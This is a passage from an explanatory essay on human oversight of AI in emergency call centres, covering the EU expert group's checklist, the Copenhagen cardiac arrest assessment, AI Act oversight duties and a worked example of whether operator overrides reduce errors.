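A centre can combine all three, but the definitions can be confusing. Under a literal reading, the person on the loop can intervene during design but only watch afterwards, whereas most people use the term for a supervisor who can also step in. Zicari and colleagues rank the three forms by degree of human involvement, from human-in-command (most) to human-on-the-loop (least). This ranking doesn't fit the definitions well, since a manager in command of a system may never see an individual call.

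AI HLEG writes that human intervention in every decision is "in many cases" neither possible nor desirable. Both points apply to emergency work. New Orleans uses AI to screen crash calls only when every call-taker is busy, so nobody is free to intervene. Intervention may also be undesirable, since overrides in the Swedish trial probably made the choice of patient slightly worse on average.

The group adds that, other things being equal, the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. A centre could easily misuse this rule by testing less just because a dispatcher is in front of the screen, without considering how much oversight that dispatcher can exercise. Someone who has 30 seconds, doesn't know how often the system is wrong and has no other evidence can exercise very little, so the system needs nearly as much testing as one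 that runs alone. The group was writing for every industry, so it understandably doesn't say how much testing is enough, but this leaves the hardest decision to the centre.

### Turning the questions into evidence

Most of the questions in ALTAI invite a yes or a no. A centre could say yes, it has procedures against overreliance, because it once emailed staff a warning. The answer is worth more if an outsider can ask to see something. The right-hand column below is an interpretation for dispatch centres, since the expert group doesn't specify any of it:

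| What the expert group asks | What a centre should be able to show |
|---|---|
| Have the people who oversee the system had specific training in doing so? | Who completed it, which errors they practised on, and when they train next |
| Are there procedures to prevent overreliance? | The question operators must ask a caller before acting on an output, and a monthly sample of calls showing how often they asked it |
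| Is there a stop button, or a procedure for safely aborting an operation? | The named person on each shift who may use it, and how long the handover took in the last drill |
| Are there tested fallback plans? | The results of the last drill without the system, including how long callers waited |
| Is there a procedure for low-confidence outputs? | A written instruction that differs from the one for high-confidence outputs |
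| Are there ways to detect and respond to harmful effects? | A log of suspected errors, and the named person who reviews it every week |
| Does the centre log the system's recommendations? | One record per case with the output, the software version, the operator's decision and the outcome |
| Could the system de-skill staff, and what is the centre doing about it? | Operators' results in drills without the system, compared from year to year |

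Some of the organisations in earlier cases could have answered yes with little evidence that their safeguards worked. Baltimore County's schools told investigators that they had trained principals on gun alerts, but had no attendance logs. The Swedish centres marked low-confidence recommendations in orange, but the colour came with no instruction on what to do differently, and dispatchers followed these recommendations about as often as the red ones.

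The question about overreliance is the hardest to answer with evidence, because a log can show that an operator followed a wrong output but not whether the caller had said something that contradicted it. Someone has to listen to the calls, including those in which an operator rejected a correct output.

AI HLEG's 2020 revision kept the stop button but also left out two useful details. The 2019 list asked who the human in control was and when that person could intervene. It also asked whether the stop procedure would abort the process entirely, abort part of it or hand control to a person. These questions are the important part for a dispatch centre, because people keep calling after someone has pressed the button.

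A centre also needs to know exactly what it is stopping. At Kenwood High School, the cancellation stopped the false gun alert but not the police response. To catch this, a drill would have had to continue after the reviewers pressed "cancel", until someone confirmed that no officers were on their way.

The expert group suggests that a mixed team, including the staff who will use the system, fill in the list. In a dispatch centre, the team should include someone who works nights, when there may be no supervisor or technician to ask for help.

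### One queue under each form of oversight

Suppose a large centre has eight patients waiting, an ambulance comes free every three minutes, and software ranks the patients by risk.

With a **human in the loop**, the dispatcher sees all eight patients in ranked order, with the nurses' notes beside them, and has to approve or change the choice before the ambulance leaves. There is no fixed deadline, but after three minutes a second ambulance is waiting too. In the Swedish trial, dispatchers typically sent an ambulance 96 seconds after asking for a comparison if they could see the score, and 202 seconds if they couldn't. At those speeds, deciding where to send an hour's 20 ambulances would take 32 minutes with the ranking and 67 minutes without it.

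Switching off the ranking therefore wouldn't lose anyone's place, because the list could go back to the nurses' priorities and the waiting times. But a single dispatcher would fall further and further behind. The supervisor who switches it off should put a second dispatcher on the queue at the same moment. (The Swedish times are medians from smaller centres, where dispatchers may have been doing other things as well, so a centre should time its own staff.)

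With a **human on the loop**, the software sends the ambulances and the dispatcher watches. The screen might show each assignment for 20 seconds before it goes to the crew. In that time the dispatcher can notice that the man third in the queue is lying on an icy pavement, if the screen shows where he is, but can't ask the nurse who took the call. An unsure dispatcher needs a button that holds one ambulance while the others carry on, because otherwise the only choices are to let it go or stop everything.

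Stopping everything means no more ambulances leave until a person chooses a patient. If the handover takes five minutes, one or two ambulances will be standing idle by the end of it. The person who takes over will also be out of practice. Crews already on the road should keep going unless someone recalls them.

With a **human in command**, the duty manager decides whether to use the ranking on a given night, whether it should recommend or assign, and whether to leave out some patients, such as those whose callers needed an interpreter. The manager looks at trends rather than individual patients: how often dispatchers override the ranking, how ill the patients turn out to be, and how long those at the bottom have waited. The manager usually has days to decide, but may have only minutes after a faulty software update. A planned shutdown of the ranking can wait for a quiet hour with extra staff.

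None of these arrangements automatically protects the patient at the bottom of the list. If patients with higher scores keep arriving, someone with a low score may never reach the top, and a dispatcher who checks only the top entry will never notice. The centre would need to set a maximum wait, after which a nurse rings the patient back and updates the notes.

Under the expert group's rule, a centre should test more before moving from the first arrangement to the second. It could run the software in the background while dispatchers continue to decide, then ask clinicians to compare the two sets of choices. If the clinicians checked 3,000 of the software's choices and found no dangerous ones, the true rate would probably be below 1 in 1,000. A centre that sends 480 ambulances a day would collect that many choices in about a week, though checking them would take much longer. Even with that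 result, the software could still make a dangerous choice about every two days. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often dispatchers make dangerous choices themselves, so the clinicians should judge both sets without knowing which is which.

### What the assessors found in Copenhagen

Zicari and colleagues applied the guidelines to the Copenhagen cardiac arrest software using the Z-Inspection method. About 30 people took part, including philosophers, doctors, lawyers, social scientists and computer scientists. They questioned the project's leaders, worked through scenarios of the system's use, and described possible problems in their own words. Four working groups then matched each problem to the expert group's principles and requirements, and the results were merged in a workshop.

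The assessors left out Corti, the company that made the software, to avoid a conflict of interest. They did not sign a non-disclosure agreement, so they couldn't inspect the model, but they received anonymised data from the randomised trial and reproduced its findings. The paper describes the team as independent but also calls the exercise a self-assessment conducted jointly with the project's leaders. Working with the leaders gave the assessors good access but made them less independent.

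The assessors listed ten ethical issues. The first was that it was unclear whether the alert was advice or an instruction. This left open whether dispatchers should defer to a tool that detects more cardiac arrests than they do, and whether they must justify not doing so. The assessors noted that a dispatcher who ignored a correct alert would have to explain why, and that accepting an alert may sometimes be easier than refusing it. Dispatchers in Oslo described similar pressure to follow their printed cards.

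Other issues concerned alerts given without reasons, false alarms, privacy, consent, cybersecurity and whether the system was useful enough to justify its cost. The assessors also heard that the software missed more arrests when the caller was in another room, was driving to the patient, or spoke a strong dialect or a language other than Danish. Dispatchers can usually tell when one of these conditions applies, so on such calls they should give the absence of an alert even less weight than usual.

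The assessors also identified nine tensions between values and classed eight as "true dilemmas", which any AI system with the same task would face. One was between autonomy and accuracy, because an AI system acting alone "may or may not be more accurate" than one working with a dispatcher. If nobody knows which is more accurate, a trial would need to compare them before the choice could be called a dilemma.

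Elsewhere in the paper, the assessors put the point more sharply, arguing that because the software was more sensitive than dispatchers, letting dispatchers ignore its alerts would probably lead to more deaths than requiring them to obey. This argument leaves out the burden of answering false alarms, which the assessors discussed separately as a tension between safety and efficiency.

They made five preliminary recommendations:

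1. Help dispatchers understand individual predictions, for example by showing which words raised the probability.
2. Make the training data more representative, or tell dispatchers when not to rely on the software.
3. Involve possible future patients and callers in redesigning it.
4. Study how the dispatcher's questions affect its accuracy.
5. Ask the authorities whether it needs certification as a medical device.

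The second and fourth would help most with cross-checking. If a particular question about breathing made the software's answer more reliable, dispatchers could ask that question early on every call. The benefit of the first is less certain, since explanations have had mixed results in experiments. The assessors also suggested that an explanation might point to tone of voice or breath sounds, but they reported that the version in use analysed only words.

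The guidelines don't strictly require explanations either. Amann and colleagues point out that the expert group considers them useful but accepts other forms of transparency, such as openness about a system's limitations. Copenhagen could have partly done this by telling dispatchers how often alerts were correct and on which calls the software did worst.

Zicari and colleagues left verifying the claims to a later paper, so their list is best read as well-informed suspicions. Their account of the dispatchers' role, for example, needed checking. They write in one place that dispatchers helped to design the alert in workshops, and in another that dispatchers "were not involved in the system design". Both could be true if the second remark refers to the model, but the difference matters when explaining why dispatchers didn't respond to the alert.

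They also state that the software "clearly decreases the dispatchers' autonomy". This is hard to reconcile with a trial in which dispatchers behaved almost the same with or without the alert.

### What a good score would have hidden

The assessment caught several real weaknesses, including the unclear role of the alert and the missing feedback from ambulance crews. It is hard to know how much the guidelines helped, because 30 experts might have found the same problems without them. The assessors credit the guidelines mainly with giving people from different fields a common language and stopping a discussion that could have gone on indefinitely. They were also surprised by how difficult it was to apply such general principles to one system. Vetter, Amann and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons Learned from Assessing Trustworthy AI in Practice*, likewise find ethics guidelines in general too abstract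 to check easily against a specific system.

The assessment also has a gap when its issues are sorted by the expert group's headings. The working groups filed two of the ten issues under human agency, none under human oversight and, despite the server failures during the trial, none under fallback plans. ALTAI includes questions about outages, duplicate systems and tested fallback plans, so going through it line by line would probably have raised the problem. An open discussion among ethicists and doctors was more likely to raise the question of whether a dispatcher must justify ignoring an alert, so a centre would do well to use both methods.

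A more serious weakness is that the expert group asks about overreliance but not about underreliance. Copenhagen would have done well on the human oversight questions because its dispatchers had some training and made every decision themselves. But its answers about stop buttons would not have revealed the cardiac arrests that dispatchers missed even with an alert on the screen.

The list also has no question about how long the overseer has to decide, or whether past overrides turned out to be right. A centre could easily cover both by recording the time between each output and the operator's decision, and by comparing the outcomes of accepted and rejected outputs once a year. Without these figures, a manager can show that operators are allowed to override the system, but not that they have time to do so or that they do it well.

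Zicari and colleagues criticise the guidelines as a static checklist that doesn't account for changes in a system over time. This is a little unfair, because AI HLEG asks in ALTAI whether the organisation has a way to decide when a changed system needs a new review. Z-Inspection makes a stronger objection in a slide presentation (2024), which is that the checklist doesn't validate the answers. An organisation that buys a system, assesses it and keeps the results to itself has little reason to look for problems.

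The assessors concluded that independent experts should be able to examine a system before anyone deploys it. In Copenhagen, the assessment came out months after the software had gone into regular use. In an earlier assessment, they could have asked the service to decide, before the first alert appeared, what dispatchers had to do in response.

People still use the 2019 framework. *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (2026) describes a project in which Z-Inspection helped the designers of a diabetes prediction tool examine their early decisions. The project also included a human rights assessment based on standards that apply in South Korea. Involving assessors at the design stage avoids the timing problem in Copenhagen. *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* (2025) suggests that such assessments can also prepare an organisation for its legal obligations. That seems reasonable for a dispatch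 centre that has kept the logs and run the drills, because it will need much of the same evidence, but a completed checklist without them would be little help.

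## The AI Act: override and training as legal duties

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns much of what the voluntary 2019 guidelines recommended into law. A company that sells software for ranking emergency calls will have to design it so that people can oversee it, and the service that uses it will have to put trained people with enough authority in charge. Neither duty applies yet, because EU lawmakers postponed both in July 2026.

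### Which emergency systems are high-risk

Most of the Act's duties concern "high-risk" systems, which it allows. Point 5(d) of Annex III covers systems used to evaluate and classify emergency calls, to dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid, to set priorities among those responses, or to triage emergency patients.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, include an example that closely matches Copenhagen's cardiac arrest alert. The example is software that transcribes a call live, compares it with past calls and searches for signs of a life-threatening emergency. Software that picks out life-threatening calls in a queue is high-risk too, even if a call-taker decides what to do about them. The Swedish risk score isn't among the examples, but ranking patients who are waiting for an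 ambulance clearly sets priorities.

Having a person make the final decision doesn't exempt a vendor's system from the high-risk label. The Commission writes that classification depends on a system's intended purpose, which human involvement doesn't change. That fits the Swedish evidence, where dispatchers made every decision but seeing the score changed about a quarter of their decisions.

Other tools are harder to place:

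| Tool | How the Commission's draft treats it |
|---|---|
| Transcribes calls and identifies keywords | Outside point 5(d) |
| Extracts keywords from police calls and assesses urgency | High-risk |
| Models how a wildfire might spread | Outside point 5(d) |
| Interprets weather risks so that commanders can position crews in advance | Covered by point 5(d) but exempt |
| Predicts a wildfire and recommends where to send staff | High-risk |
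| Shows a commander where casualties are and their body temperature | Covered by point 5(d) but exempt |

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a listed system that, for example, does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, as long as the system doesn't profile people.

Software that transcribes emergency calls can be hard to distinguish from software that classifies them. Sumter County, Florida, uses a tool that transcribes calls and flags words such as "cardiac arrest" so that a dispatcher can send help sooner. The Act doesn't apply there, but a European centre could buy something similar. That tool would look like transcription if its maker described the flags as a reading aid and like classification if the maker described them as signs of urgency, though a dispatcher would probably react to them in the same way. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus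 on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the definition of intended purpose also covers sales materials, so a company can't settle the question through careful wording in the manual alone.

Transcription is left out mainly because the Act covers evaluating and classifying emergency calls but not writing them down. This is hard to defend on safety grounds, since a call-taker may have less reason to doubt a fluent but wrong transcript than a surprising risk score. The exclusion is narrower than it looks, however, because the Commission treats connected components as one system. If a transcript feeds a triage score, the provider can't exempt the transcription component separately.

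The draft has no example of software that summarises emergency calls. The closest example, on the European Commission's *Essential Services* page, is software that summarises interviews with people applying for benefits. It is exempt if the case handler was present at the interview and can check the summary. A call-taker who has just spoken to the caller could also check a summary of the call, but an ambulance crew that receives only the summary could not.

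Sensors raise a different problem because nobody has made an emergency call. The Commission would apply point 5(d) to a system that detects emergencies only if its maker specifically intends it to decide when or where to send responders. A company selling gun detection to a European school might therefore stay outside point 5(d) by saying that its system only alerts staff, even though such an alert in Florida brought an officer to a school within minutes.

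It is also unclear whether voice agents on non-emergency lines are high-risk. The Commission suggests taking the meaning of "emergency call" from EU telecoms law, which refers to people contacting an emergency centre to request emergency relief. Most callers to a non-emergency line aren't requesting such relief. But an agent that transfers a caller who reports chest pains is separating emergencies from other calls, which is a good argument for treating it as high-risk.

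These answers could still change. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) say that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*.

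### What applies now

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The duty on AI literacy, which the Omnibus weakened in July 2026 |
| 2 August 2026 | Most general rules, including a duty to design voice agents so that callers know they are talking to AI |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including point 5(d) |
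| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, which can include medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Lawmakers blamed the delay partly on late technical standards. A provider that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the part of the Act it covers. By October 2026 only one standard had been published, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its publisher keeps updated. The Commission has also yet to publish its guidelines on the duties themselves. A centre preparing now therefore has the wording of the Act but little official help in applying it.

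The 2030 deadline gives public services a reason to buy early. If a public dispatch centre's system is in service before 2 December 2027, the centre has until August 2030 to comply, unless the system's design changes significantly before then. A centre that starts using a new product after that date gets no grace period. An older system intended only for private ambulance companies might never have to comply if nobody redesigns it.

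Article 4, on AI literacy, is the only training duty in force. It originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. European Union lawmakers argued that the stricter duty didn't suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular.

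A dispatch centre that offered its staff no training or guidance on its AI would probably still breach Article 4. One that offered a general online course might comply, even if its operators didn't know how often their cardiac arrest alerts were wrong. An advantage of the duty is that it covers all AI systems, including transcription. The Omnibus didn't change the stronger oversight duties in Articles 14 and 26.

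### Article 14: what the provider must make possible

The Act divides responsibility between a *provider*, which develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name, and a *deployer*, which uses it. In Copenhagen these would be Corti and the emergency medical service. A service that builds its own tool is both. Under Article 25, a service can also become a provider by changing a product's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, for example by using a transcription tool's flags to rank callers. The original supplier must then tell the service about known limitations and failures, unless the supplier had clearly ruled out such a change.

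Article 14 requires a provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build in the necessary measures or specify some for the deployer to carry out. The table sets out the five things an overseer must be able to do. The other two columns are an interpretation for dispatch centres:

| The overseer must be able to | What the provider could build or supply | What the emergency service could do |
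|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice malfunctions | Error rates, including for noisy lines and strong accents | Measure errors on its own calls |
| Remain aware of automation bias | A screen on which disagreeing is as easy as agreeing | Have operators practise with wrong outputs |
| Interpret the output correctly | A plain statement of what each score or colour means | Ask operators to explain it |
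| Disregard, override or reverse the output | A control that takes effect within seconds | Give operators time and permission to use it |
| Intervene in the system or stop it safely | A stop function that keeps every caller's place | Have someone ready to take over the queue |

The provider's accuracy figures are not enough to understand a system's limits. As in Copenhagen, the share of alerts that are correct also depends on how common the emergency is among a centre's calls, which the provider may not know.

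Article 14's item on automation bias is the weakest, because it requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of the bias. Physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when the advice was wrong, so awareness offers little protection. Like the 2019 guidelines, Article 14 leaves out underreliance.

Judging by Sweden's red and orange marks, a provider could easily claim to have helped operators interpret its output when it hadn't. An inspector could learn more by asking five operators what orange means than by reading the manual.

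Under the item on override, the overseer must be able to reject an output "in any particular situation". This would probably rule out a ban on overriding the Swedish score, even though the overrides seem to have made results slightly worse. It wouldn't obviously stop a centre from asking for a reason or a quick second opinion. Reversing an output is harder than disregarding it, since a caller may already have hung up after a voice agent reassured them.

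The Act also requires a system to halt "in a safe state" when someone stops it. For emergency work, this could reasonably mean that the software is in a safe state only once a person has taken over its calls.

### Article 26: what the service must do

Article 26 requires the emergency service to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", but sets no minimum hours, syllabus or pass mark. A centre could formally comply with a short course, although the experiments on training suggest that practice with the system's actual errors would help more.

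Authority to override the AI has to mean more than permission, because operators who risk blame only when they override will tend to accept its output, much as Oslo's dispatchers followed their cards. Support could include a supervisor who can take a call while an operator checks something, which is particularly useful at night.

The service must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to pose a risk, and report serious incidents. It must keep the system's logs for at least six months, a minimum that is too short for a centre that reviews its overrides once a year. It must tell staff before it introduces the system, and tell people when a listed system helps to make decisions about them. Once these duties apply, a European service could not lawfully use a high-risk system on medical calls in secret, as Seattle's fire department did with its AI.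 The Act doesn't settle how to inform someone who is calling about a cardiac arrest, though a public notice would at least not delay the call.

The European Emergency Number Association's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* (2024) calls the obligations "relatively light" because many services already have the necessary processes. It adds that monitoring, testing and documenting those processes may still take significant work. "Relatively light" seems right if a centre only has to describe its oversight, but too optimistic if it has to show that operators catch errors.

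Enforcement may be weaker for public centres. The Act allows large fines for breaches of Article 26, but each country decides how far its own public bodies can be fined. An authority could still order a centre to correct a breach, and that order may matter more than a fine that one public body pays to another.

### The argument that oversight laws don't work

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) reviews 41 such policies and argues that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them, such as spotting and correcting an algorithm's errors. It also argues that the promise of oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a bad algorithm, because a person is supposedly there to catch its mistakes.

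In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Elish (2019) adds the objection that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and its makers. The title compares the operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators took much of the blame although a control-room light had misled them about whether a valve was closed.

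A dispatcher could be in the same position. Suppose software ranks a stroke patient as low priority, the dispatcher agrees within ten seconds, and the patient dies. The log records that a trained person with the power to override accepted the ranking. It may not record that six other patients were waiting or that the nurse's notes left out the drooping face. The software company can say its product only made a recommendation, and the emergency service can produce a training certificate.

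The AI Act places its duties on the provider and the service, not on the dispatcher. A dispatcher could cite Article 26 in their defence if the service had failed to provide training or support. But employers can discipline staff under other rules, and the records the Act requires may give them more evidence to use against an individual. A centre could reduce this risk by also logging the conditions of each decision, including queue length, the time available and what the screen showed.

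Green's first objection is convincing for hurried dispatchers but too sweeping for emergency work as a whole. Baltimore County's reviewers rejected the false gun alert within two minutes. They had a clear role, a video to check and no caller on the line. Whether people can oversee a system depends on such conditions, so a centre has to test its own staff with its own software rather than relying only on research about people in general.

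Green similarly argues that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and that the public should be able to review both before the agency goes ahead. This would move much of the responsibility from the operator to the institution, which can change the software or the staffing, or reconsider using the algorithm. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, also argues that the person in the loop needs a real job, and that oversight "should cost a little up front and save us a great deal after."

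The Act partly answers Green's criticism. It also requires providers to manage risks and test accuracy, so human oversight isn't meant to be the only safeguard. Before using a high-risk system, public bodies must assess its effect on fundamental rights, describe how they will carry out human oversight, and send the results to the national authority. But the Act doesn't explicitly require a trial showing that overseers notice errors. The best legal basis for demanding one is the word "effectively" in Article 14. Green's criticism is much weaker if authorities require proof that oversight is effective, but it applies almost unchanged if they accept a description of the controls.

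A small centre may lack the staff to test the software before using it, and patients lose out if the tests delay a useful tool. Running the software in the background during the tests would at least provide local error rates.

### What would show that an override works

Suppose a centre buys software that marks each call as urgent or able to wait, and 4% of its marks are wrong. Before launch, 40 operators each handle 20 simulated calls, half of them marked wrongly. They override 70% of the wrong marks and 5% of the correct ones, which seems like good oversight.

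If they behaved the same way on 10,000 real calls, the results would be:

| | Software was right | Software was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operator followed the mark | 9,120 | 120 |
| Operator overrode the mark | 480 | 280 |

The operators would correct 280 errors and introduce 480 new ones, raising the total from 400 to 600. Correct marks are so common that rejecting even a small share of them can add more errors than catching most of the wrong ones removes. With these figures, overriding reduces errors only if operators reject fewer than about 2.9% of the correct marks.

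Nearly two thirds of the operators' overrides were mistakes, but a manager who knew only that they had overridden 7.6% of marks might present this as proof of active oversight. The simulation's 5% figure has a margin of error of at least two percentage points either way, and operators who keep seeing wrong marks may become unusually suspicious. The centre should repeat the simulation with many more correct marks.

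It should also count the two kinds of error separately. If all 280 corrections got urgent patients faster help and all 480 mistakes sent a fast ambulance to someone who could have waited, there would be fewer than two unnecessary responses for each patient helped, which many services would accept. If the 480 mistakes left urgent patients waiting, the override would be dangerous. A centre with mixed results could let operators raise a priority on their own but require a colleague's agreement to lower one, as long as a colleague is always available.

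After launch, the centre would need evidence on four more points:

- **Timing.** The log should show whether each override took effect before the crew set off or the caller hung up. An override that usually arrives afterwards is only a correction to the record.
- **Reach.** Staff could follow 300 overrides through to the crew's screen. If all of them arrive, the true failure rate is probably below 1%.
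- **Missed errors.** Clinicians should review calls in which the operator followed the software, without seeing its mark. In the example, about 1.3% of those calls were wrong, so a sample of 300 would contain only about four. The centre would need a few thousand to estimate the rate well.
- **Blame.** The centre should compare how often it investigates wrong overrides and wrong acceptances of similar seriousness. A large difference would suggest that operators have a reason not to use their authority.

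These results would fit well in the rights assessment. The European Commission published a draft template for it on 16 November 2026 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). Emergency services have until 15 January 2027 to comment, and they could ask for the template to include a question about how often overseers caught the system's errors in testing.
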